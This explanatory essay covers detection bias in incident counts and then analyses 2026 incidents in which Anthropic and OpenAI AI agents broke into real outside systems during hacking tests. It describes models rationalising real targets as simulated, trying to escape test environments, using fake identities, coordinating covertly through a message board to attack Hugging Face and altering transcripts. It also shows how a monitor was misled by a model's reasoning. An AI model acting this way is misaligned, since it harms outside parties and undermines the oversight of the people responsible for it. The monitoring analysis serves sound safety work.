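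The researchers also simulated officers finding additional crime in the places the algorithm chose, and the algorithm then selected those places even more often. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) adds that this would happen even if the initial data were representative, so the feedback, unlike the comparison with drug use, doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. That comparison also assumes that people commit drug offences near home. The Markup (2021) points out that the study didn't use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. The feedback should also be weaker for crimes such as burglary, which victims usually report whether or not a patrol is nearby.

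The police chief could have discovered her mistake by dividing each district's findings by its number of patrols. In the first month, both districts had four findings per patrol. Once she stops sending patrols south, she can no longer make that comparison, so she should always send a few patrols to places chosen at random.

### Why larger events turn up first

A long oil slick is easier to see than a short one, and an auditor is more likely to notice a million-pound fraud than a hundred-pound one. Early findings therefore tend to overstate the average severity of harm.

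Suppose ten large accidents a year each cause $100,000 of damage and 90 small ones each cause $10,000, so the average is $19,000. If investigators detect 80% of the large accidents and 10% of the small ones, they find 17 accidents with an average cost of about $52,000. If better monitoring later lets them detect 90% of the large ones and 60% of the small ones, they find 63 with an average cost of about $23,000. Accidents seem to have become nearly four times as common and less than half as serious, but only the monitoring has changed. The first 17 findings still covered 47% of the damage, so an incomplete count can include much of the total harm.

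Monitoring is also more likely to catch events that last longer. An inspector who visits once every 30 days has a two-in-three chance of seeing a leak that lasts 20 days, but only a one-in-30 chance of seeing one that lasts a day. If the two kinds are equally common, the average leak lasts 10.5 days, but the average leak she finds lasts about 19 days.

An increase only in the incidents that are easiest to miss may be a false trend caused by better detection. Landsea et al. (2010) found that Atlantic storms lasting two days or less had increased from fewer than one a year in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to about five a year since 2000, while longer storms had increased little, if at all. Vecchi and Knutson, in *Historical Changes in Atlantic Hurricane and Tropical Storms*, know of no effect of climate change that would add only the shortest storms, but better observation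 would be expected to have that effect.

### Counts of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that relies mainly on news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). Reports had already risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME. A separate OECD monitor, which automatically collects news stories in several languages, recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326.

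These figures are good evidence that recorded incidents have increased. The two sources confirm each other less strongly than they might seem to, because both depend on news coverage and would rise if journalists became more interested in AI. Editors also keep adding incidents from past years, so a fair comparison would use each year's total as it stood the same length of time after that year ended.

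Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate incident counts into three parts: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely someone is to report the harm. The AIID count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. A 55% increase in any one of these parts alone would produce that rise.

Accounting for changes in use could even reverse the trend. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. If spending quadrupled while incidents rose by 55%, incidents per dollar fell by 61%. But spending is a poor measure of exposure for many harms. A criminal can cheaply make a fake video that reaches millions of people. Trout and colleagues also warn that under-reporting in the AIID may be growing, which would make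 the true increase larger than the recorded one.

A single category can be even harder to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among users in the United States. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were broader accounts, one of which used a statement by OpenAI about its users. They estimated that the entries represented two conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The individual cases can't explain a jump of that size, so most of it probably comes from the broader accounts. Harm can appear to begin in the year a company first publishes a figure for it.

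Other studies describe which harms are missing. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, and that people submit only a very small fraction of published stories to the AIID. Nearly all the submitted stories are in English. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly seldom appear. Students and employees may also hide their use of AI. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence on a chatbot as an example of a slow harm that is probably undercounted. It also warns that one product can generate many entries and that different databases may record related events separately.

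Company rankings have the same problems. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) ranked Tesla first among companies in the AIID that use AI systems, with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook with 36. These counts aren't adjusted for how many people used each company's systems or how closely reporters followed the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent, but acknowledges that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

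Three kinds of evidence would help distinguish an increase in harm from an increase in reporting. Companies could publish how often people use their systems for a given purpose, so that researchers could calculate the number of incidents per use. Researchers could search the same newspapers for each year, using the same terms and spending the same number of hours. They could also measure the overlap between the AIID and the OECD monitor. If a growing share of the incidents on each list also appeared on the other, better detection would be a likely explanation, although growing reliance on the same news stories could have the same effect.

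Comparing incidents by severity also helps distinguish more harm from better detection. If better reporting explains the increase, recorded minor incidents should rise faster than serious ones, as short storms did. Court cases, insurance claims and compulsory crash reports are more useful for this comparison than news stories, as long as the rules for recording them haven't changed.

### Checks before asserting a pattern

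An investigator should start by mapping the search effort. For each place and period, she should record the number of findings and how many visits, hours or records the search involved. She should leave places that nobody searched blank instead of marking them zero. She can then calculate findings per visit, but she should allow for differences in how well each visit worked, since a visit in a storm is less effective than one in clear weather.

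Next, she should compare places or periods that were searched equally well. For hurricanes, the United States coast came closest to meeting this condition. The waste regulator could limit the comparison to visits made in dry weather. If the trend disappears in such a comparison, uneven detection probably produced it. But the comparison may include few findings, so she should check whether there are enough to reveal a real trend.

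Finally, she should check cases where the pattern predicts no harm. Anthropic's incidents shared an evaluation partner, for example, but that points to the partner only if reviewers also searched runs with other partners. Suppose all 12 incidents at another company involved contractor A. If reviewers read 900 of A's records and 100 of contractor B's, and harm was equally common in both, there would be a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that every incident involved A. With 500 records from each, the chance would be 0.02%. Reading another 800 of B's records would therefore test the pattern much better than finding a thirteenth incident among A's.

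## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about partial records

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by running commands and reading the results. Both companies stored a transcript of each run, containing the model's instructions, written reasoning and commands, and the results of those commands. Few investigators in any field have such detailed records, yet the early accounts of these incidents missed some events and misread others.

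The tests measured how well the models could hack. Anthropic ran its models without the classifiers (programs that detect and block misuse) and monitoring that protect its public products, to find out what the underlying model could do. OpenAI also switched off the hacking classifiers on one of its models, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Removing the safeguards made harm more likely and removed one way of noticing it. Because the safeguards were off, the incidents can't show how often the public versions of these models would do the same.

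### How three incidents became four

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, had found three incidents by 24 July, and disclosed them on 30 July.

In each of the three incidents, a model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. One incident involved four runs, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional company's name. The other two involved one run each. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In the other, an internal research model broke into a third organisation's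 application.

Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed anything, so a count based on their reports would have been zero.

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It used AI agents for the search because it had a huge number of transcripts and wanted to publish quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, staff found another set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. One of these runs contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

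Going by Anthropic's account, the July search appears to have missed the incident because its list of transcripts was incomplete. A scan of the omitted transcripts found it, so reading the original 141,006 runs more carefully would not have helped. But Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts were omitted or why its search agents passed over them, so the agents may have misread some sign of internet access when they compiled the list.

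The fourth incident, a single run, also moved the apparent start of the problem back by three months. In July, Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April, but this one took place in January.

### What the wider scan supports

Anthropic then searched much more widely:

| Search | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 test runs | Three incidents (six runs) |
| August | The set that the July search had missed | One more incident (one run) |
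| Wider scan | About 481 million transcripts | The same four incidents |

The 481 million transcripts included training environments, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents (helpers that a main agent starts). A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and found no other case "of similar or worse severity".

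This frame is about 3,400 times larger than July's, but exposure didn't grow by the same factor. One run with several subagents can produce several transcripts, and many of the added transcripts may come from tasks where a break-in was never likely. The null finding also covers only severe cases, so Anthropic could have found many minor cases and still reported no severe ones.

An incident became a finding only if it passed both stages. Claude never reviewed the 472 million transcripts that the first stage left unflagged, so the process missed any incidents among them, however well the second stage worked.

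The four known incidents provide a rough test of the whole scan. If its sensitivity is s, the chance that it finds all four is s⁴, which falls below 5% when s is below 47%. Finding all four therefore supports a sensitivity of at least 47% at the 95% level. If the scan also flagged all seven runs, counting runs instead of incidents would raise that figure to 65%. But it is safer to count incidents, because four of the runs were near copies of one another.

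With a sensitivity of 47%, finding nothing new is compatible with up to four additional severe incidents. The limit is one at 90% sensitivity and 13 at 20%. The limit of four combines two pessimistic assumptions, so it is not a likely value.

Even the 47% may be too high, because Anthropic knew about the four incidents before it ran the scan. If its staff adjusted the scan until it caught them, it would have found all four whatever its sensitivity to other incidents. Anthropic doesn't say whether they did. The known incidents were also conspicuous, with between about 10 and 34 hours of active work in each run. A five-minute break-in would have left far fewer traces. Claude may also share blind spots with the models it reviewed, since one of Anthropic's Claude-based monitors accepted Mythos 5's claims that its surroundings were simulated.

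Comparing the July search with the wider scan, as in capture–recapture, doesn't solve this problem. Both searches looked for signs of internet access, so they would tend to miss the same incidents.

### Six runs in 141,006

Dividing the six harmful runs from July by the 141,006 runs reviewed gives one in 23,500, but this figure doesn't measure how often these models attack outsiders when they have the opportunity.

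These incidents could happen only because the connection was open. In most of them, the model had also become stuck. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without finding the flag. The internal model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept the run going.

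The rate of harm should therefore be calculated over the runs in which the connection was open and the model got stuck. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", but did not count how many of them had a working connection or how many had a stuck model. Harm followed in 1% of the runs that met both conditions if there were 600 of them, but in half if there were only 12.

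Anthropic later built a simulated version of the faulty task, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%, and Opus 4.7 in 22%.

The 82% rate is about 19,000 times the rate of one in 23,500. The two are compatible because the lower rate is an average over several models and thousands of tests, most of which may have offered no opportunity for harm, while the 82% comes from one model in a situation designed to tempt it.

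The 82% figure also has problems. An AI auditor ran each simulation and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. "Severely harmful" actions included faking an identity or deceiving a person, as well as breaking into a system. In every harmful run, the model had correctly reasoned that the situation was fake in some way. The range of about 76% to 88% accounts only for sampling error, not for any of these problems. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users create similar conditions.

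The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a much smaller set of 122 runs. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model again ran without its hacking safeguards, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The connection was therefore not a fault affecting an unknown number of runs.

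A small set of runs is useful when its denominator is known. One harmful run in 122 would be a rate of 0.8%, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 4.5%. Six would be 4.9%, with an interval from about 2% to 10%. Six in 141,006 gives a far narrower interval, from 0.002% to 0.009%, but that rate mostly reflects how many harmless runs Anthropic included. The institute's rate would still apply only to its own tasks and the model it tested.

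### Whether the partner is the pattern

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, an outside partner. An obvious conclusion is that Irregular's tests were unusually dangerous.

In July the evidence for this was weak, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 141,006 runs used Irregular's tests. If all runs with an open connection were equally risky, the chance that all four incidents involved Irregular would be 66% if its tests made up 90% of those runs, and 6% if they made up half.

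The wider scan strengthens the case, since it covered many transcripts from elsewhere and found no similar incident. The case would be even stronger if Anthropic had published how many of those transcripts came from runs that could reach the internet, because runs without a connection are not evidence that other partners' tests were safer.

The four incidents are also not independent. The early version of Opus 4.6 left its test environment by the same route as the internal research model. If one error made several incidents possible, the later ones add little evidence about the partner's general standards. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that either could have caught it by checking the internet connections beforehand.

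The four incidents shared a faulty connection, which explains how the models could reach real systems but not why they attacked them. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the UK institute's tests, where there was no such fault and Irregular's configuration played no part. Anthropic left that incident out of its review, so the finding that all four happened at one partner is partly a result of which incidents it counted. In simulated coding tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in about 60% of runs. Changing partners alone would therefore remove one route to harm but would not change how the models behave.

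### What the models wrote and what they did

A complete transcript can still leave out something an investigator wants to know. Anthropic's transcripts contain the models' written reasoning, and in July Anthropic took much of it at face value. It wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that those systems were part of a simulation. It therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a training failure.

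By September, Anthropic had revised its assessment. It wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on the models' own statements, and that the incidents showed biased reasoning and recklessness.

The July inference was weak because Mythos 5 would probably have written much the same thing whether it was mistaken or making excuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that sincerely but wrongly believes its surroundings are simulated says so in 95% of such runs, and a model that is rationalising says so in 85%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so the statement barely favours a sincere mistake over an excuse.

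Anthropic needed evidence that would distinguish between the two. It first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run, one at a time, and asked whether the result came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In the original run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning at about 1% of actions and as simulated at 72%. It hadn't addressed the question at the other 27%. The comparison isn't perfect, because Anthropic asked the copies directly while the original model commented unprompted. But that can't explain the whole difference, since the original model almost always called the evidence simulated when it took a position.

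Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it believed the systems were simulated, stronger evidence that they were real should have made it attack less often.

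A plain statement that a host was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model's beliefs about its surroundings therefore had some effect on its actions. The replays suggest that it would go ahead as long as it could find a reason to call the systems simulated. That fits recklessness better than an honest mistake, but it doesn't show that the model was knowingly writing falsehoods, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave weak hints of unstated doubts, but these tools sometimes produce false explanations.

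The same replays undermined a more hopeful finding. In July, Anthropic had reported that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, and had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been luck.

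A 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions can add up over a long run. If the blocks were independent, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. The chance could be much lower if its decisions were closely linked, so that a model that continued once would keep continuing. Anthropic doesn't know which case applies. Either way, one run couldn't show how the newest model usually behaves, even with a full record of everything it wrote.

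### Early signals at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident was much larger. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. Roughly 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Wijk and colleagues. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

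The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands, so the 700 that joined were a few per cent of the total at most. They were 58% of the agents that used the board between 8 and 13 July, but some of those agents stopped running before the attack began. Among 533 agents that were active on the board at the time, more than 90% joined. This last figure is the best guide to what agents did once they had the opportunity, while the share of all launched agents is the best guide to how often OpenAI's tests led to an attack.

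OpenAI had received signals before this. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May. On 26 June, an agent gained administrator access to the shared store. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused several evaluations, dealt with the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July agents were exchanging messages again.

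The monitoring had produced a signal, and staff had examined it. The repair addressed one problem they had recognised, the administrator access, but agents needed only ordinary permissions to post messages. Recognising part of a harm can be as harmful as missing it, because people may restart a system believing they have fixed it.

Switching to a fresh store also erased the earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch and no messages between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI assured them that no critical steps were missing from that period. There was an obvious innocent reason for wiping the store, so the loss isn't evidence of concealment, but outsiders can no longer check OpenAI's assurance.

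### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

The review began on 30 July with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon added about 200 more. It had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This is a sensible way to find the most important transcripts quickly, but it can't show what share of the total activity they contain.

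On their second visit, in early August, Wijk and colleagues tested how complete their transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the agents behind only three of those in their roughly 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for agents that the search had missed, the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

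Three out of 15 is compatible with anything from 4% to 48%, so the larger sample was worth the effort. The difference between three and six came from authors the first search missed, not from sampling, because the messages and transcripts were the same both times. Anyone who uses tracing to estimate how complete a set of records is should therefore check how often the tracing fails, since each failure makes the records look less complete than they are.

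For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. The batch included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the location of the main board. Because OpenAI used a simple selection rule, readers can tell exactly what the batch leaves out.

From the fuller set of records, the investigators learned that they had misread the word "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was part of an agent's name, usually an agent that went on to direct the work of hundreds of others. Because of this mistake, the investigators had not seen who was organising much of the work.

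They then traced another 100 random messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because some transcripts ended too early or were missing a section. Both conclusions are plausible, but a sample of 100 is too small to establish them precisely. Finding 99 of 100 authors supports a share of at least about 95%, and finding 93 of 100 actions supports a share between about 86% and 97%.

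The test also can't detect activity outside the board, because its sample came from the board. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents exchanged through the shared store, a figure the investigators found plausible but didn't check carefully. If the board held 95% of those messages and the transcripts contain 90% of the board's activity, the transcripts cover about 86% of the unauthorised messages in the store. Agents also passed information through outside services, though apparently much less. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board would be missing from both the messages and the transcripts.

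Most of these gaps are small compared with those in the first set, and the investigators could estimate their size. They had more difficulty with records that might be wrong. Agents had altered small parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out having missed larger alterations.

The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was off by nine hours. The known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly measured the method where it works best. The estimates were also within a few minutes of the exact times OpenAI supplied for 20 actions.

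Readers can infer a false trend even from accurate times. Activity on the board fell sharply after about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running, including all the most important coordinators. Something outside the test probably shut them down. Hugging Face didn't lock out the rest until 13 July. The fall in activity reflects a drop in the number of agents that could attack. It doesn't show that the agents lost interest, or whether those that stopped running would have given up the attack by themselves.

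### When AI agents do the reading

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so three people couldn't read them in six days. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, trace messages, and summarise what it found. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected extracts and checked what they could, but they often had to rely on its assessments.

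The analysis agents made several errors. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which went unnoticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

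Errors of this kind affect some findings more than others. A quotation from a transcript is easy to check once somebody has found it. A count such as the 700 attackers depends on thousands of separate judgements, and on a definition broad enough to include an agent that only looked for exposed Hugging Face passwords. Null findings are the hardest to check. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for agents that had tried to warn a human about what was happening. It found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. That is good evidence that warnings were rare, but the investigators don't report how reliably GPT-5.6 Sol detects warnings, so nobody can calculate how many it might have missed.

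GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. It might have presented the agents' behaviour too favourably or deceived the investigators. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have. A different company's model would have been less likely to share its weaknesses, although it could still have made mistakes.

The investigators defend their use of AI on the grounds that they would have learned much less without it. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an investigation like this one would have been impossible in six days without AI. They are therefore less confident in their account than they would be for a smaller incident whose records people could read themselves.

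### What the scope left out

OpenAI set the investigation to cover 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed.

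That scope can be criticised for leaving out much of what the public would most want to know. Wijk and colleagues could not examine the earlier incidents in training, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. They also could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its response was adequate, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. A company that can choose the dates and questions an independent report covers can keep its worst failures out of the report without withholding any documents.

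Within the scope, however, the investigators had unusually good access, and it improved when they complained. Their first draft warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from the transcripts they had. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of records, but OpenAI went ahead without it because collecting it would take too long. After their second draft repeated the warning, OpenAI assembled most of the records they had requested. By the end they had seen more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, and had interviewed nine of its researchers. They regard this as an excellent precedent.

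OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Better access doesn't answer the criticism of the report's scope. The access makes the report strong evidence about what the agents on the main board did between 8 and 13 July, but because of its scope, it provides almost no evidence about other places and dates. For example, the investigators looked for other organisations that agents had hacked on the way to Hugging Face and found no major ones apart from OpenAI, but they weren't allowed to assess whether the agents had hacked anyone for other reasons. The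 report therefore can't be used to support or rebut a claim that OpenAI's agents reached further sites that the company hasn't disclosed.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader in at least one respect, because it gives METR access to transcripts from outside the dates of the four known incidents. METR can therefore also look for incidents that Anthropic doesn't know about. The agreement also allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. The investigation will run for eight weeks at first, and the two organisations can agree to extend it. METR will also examine the January incident, which Anthropic has so far studied in much less depth than the other three.

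## What the monitoring of deployed AI systems should assume

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI learned about most of the gaps in their monitoring after something had gone wrong. A company can plan for such gaps, whether the people using its AI systems are customers, contractors or its own staff. The incidents support six assumptions about what monitoring will miss, and each affects how a company should design its monitoring.

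### Some channels are missing from the list

Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers. In May 2025, it began releasing models with classifiers meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Those classifiers did not run on any of the contractors' conversations until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which describes Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

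A software setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging of flagged traffic, so reviewers would have received nothing from this channel for the eleven months it was silent, whether or not any contractor had misbehaved.

Nobody had listed the contractor platforms as a place that needed classifiers, so better classifiers would not have helped. Anthropic wrote that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low in February and has since raised that rating to low.

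Anthropic still had the raw conversations, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations whose content could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

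Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is plausible, but the review was least thorough for the conversations most likely to involve an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Such a person would have had an excuse for asking about pathogens. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that the model flagged, finding no misuse in them is compatible with up to 34 cases of misuse among the 378.

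Anthropic also concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely to exist. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points to another case in the same document, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

A company should therefore check its list of channels against records that the monitoring team doesn't keep, such as bills, access keys and the servers' counts of what the models produced. The contractors produced about 12 million exchanges a month. If the servers had counted 500 million exchanges in a month and the monitors had received 488 million, the difference would have revealed the missing channel, even though nobody had thought of it.

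### Sensitivity is unknown until someone measures it

In a seeded test, staff put known harmful cases into the monitored stream and count how many the monitoring catches. Wind farms use the same method when they plant bird and bat carcasses to measure how many their searchers find.

Suppose a company plants 60 cases and catches them all. If the sensitivity is s, the chance of this result is s⁶⁰, which falls below 5% when s is below 95%. The test therefore supports a sensitivity of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The lower limit falls to 92% if the company misses one case and to 88% if it misses three. To support a sensitivity of at least 99%, the company would need to plant 299 cases and catch them all.

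Staff should plant harmful test cases at the start of the monitoring process and count one as caught only if somebody recognises it as harmful. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had correctly flagged some defective training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false positives. If a monitor flags 95% of harmful cases and reviewers uphold 80% of those flags, the whole process catches 76% of harmful cases.

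The result of a seeded test applies only to harms like those planted. Suppose 70% of real harms resemble the planted cases, and the monitoring catches 95% of those real harms but only 20% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is then 72.5%, even if it caught every planted case.

Anthropic's pre-release testing never included a hacking exercise that, like some of the incidents, had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Anthropic has since added one and thinks its testing probably still has other gaps. People who did not design the monitor should write some of the planted cases, because the designers are likely to test for harms they have already considered.

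### How many records to audit

An audit sample can reveal harms that nobody thought to plant as tests, because reviewers read records drawn at random, including those that no monitor flagged. The sample has to be large if the harm is rare.

Let r be the share of records that are harmful, and s the reviewers' sensitivity. Each record drawn has a probability r × s of being harmful and recognised. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of at least one finding therefore requires a sample of about:

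n = 3 ÷ (r × s)

| Share of records that are harmful | Sample needed at 50% sensitivity | Sample needed at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 | 3,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 600,000 | 330,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 60 million | 33 million |

At five minutes each, reading 600,000 records would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of one person's work.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of records an auditor has to review. The auditor divides the records into groups, or strata, and samples most heavily where harm is most likely. Suppose that 10 million records include 100 harmful ones, and that 80 of those are among the 500,000 records of runs that could reach the internet. One in 6,250 records in that group is harmful, so at 50% sensitivity a sample of 37,500 from the group is enough, compared with 600,000 without strata.

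This saving depends on knowing where harm is likely. The auditor should also sample the other 9.5 million records, but a small sample is only a weak check. If 10,000 of them yield no finding, that group could still contain as many as 5,700 harmful records. Any estimate of the total number of harmful records must give findings from this group more weight because it is sampled more lightly.

No audit sample can rule out a few serious incidents in a huge archive. When Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for incidents, the first stage left about 472 million unflagged. If those contained four break-ins and reviewers had a 50% chance of recognizing each one, they would still have a 6% chance of missing all four after reading every transcript. Random audits are much better at revealing common harms that nobody has listed.

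### Monitors fail together

Suppose a company has two monitors, each of which catches 90% of harmful cases. If they fail independently, both miss a harmful case 1% of the time, so together they catch 99%. But if 5% of harmful cases get past both monitors, the pair can't catch more than 95%. If each monitor still catches 90% overall and they fail independently on the remaining cases, the pair catches 94.7%. A third monitor with the same weakness raises this only to just under 95%.

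Anthropic tested whether several of its monitors would have caught its own incidents:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors, which can block an action before it happens | Caught the behaviour "reliably" |
| Hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a public model | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions when Claude works autonomously in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
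| New offline monitors, which read transcripts after the event | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

The offline monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning during the attack included the claim that everything was simulated, which misled the monitor into concluding that nobody was suffering real harm. Anthropic called this concerning and is trying to make the monitor harder to mislead.

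The same problem is likely to recur. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) describes the UK AI Security Institute's investigation of an incident in its own testing. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The institute found that the model's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated. A monitor that relies on such reasoning would be most likely to fail when the model misjudges or misdescribes what it is doing.

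The better results in the table are encouraging but rest on very few cases. Catching three of three incidents is evidence only that sensitivity is at least about 37%, and catching two of three is evidence only that it is at least about 14%. Anthropic's staff had also already studied these incidents when they ran the tests.

At least one monitor should judge a run by its actions and network traffic, without seeing the model's explanation. A record of connections to outside addresses would have shown that Mythos 5 was on the internet, whatever the model wrote. Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, since the offline monitors caught the other incidents.

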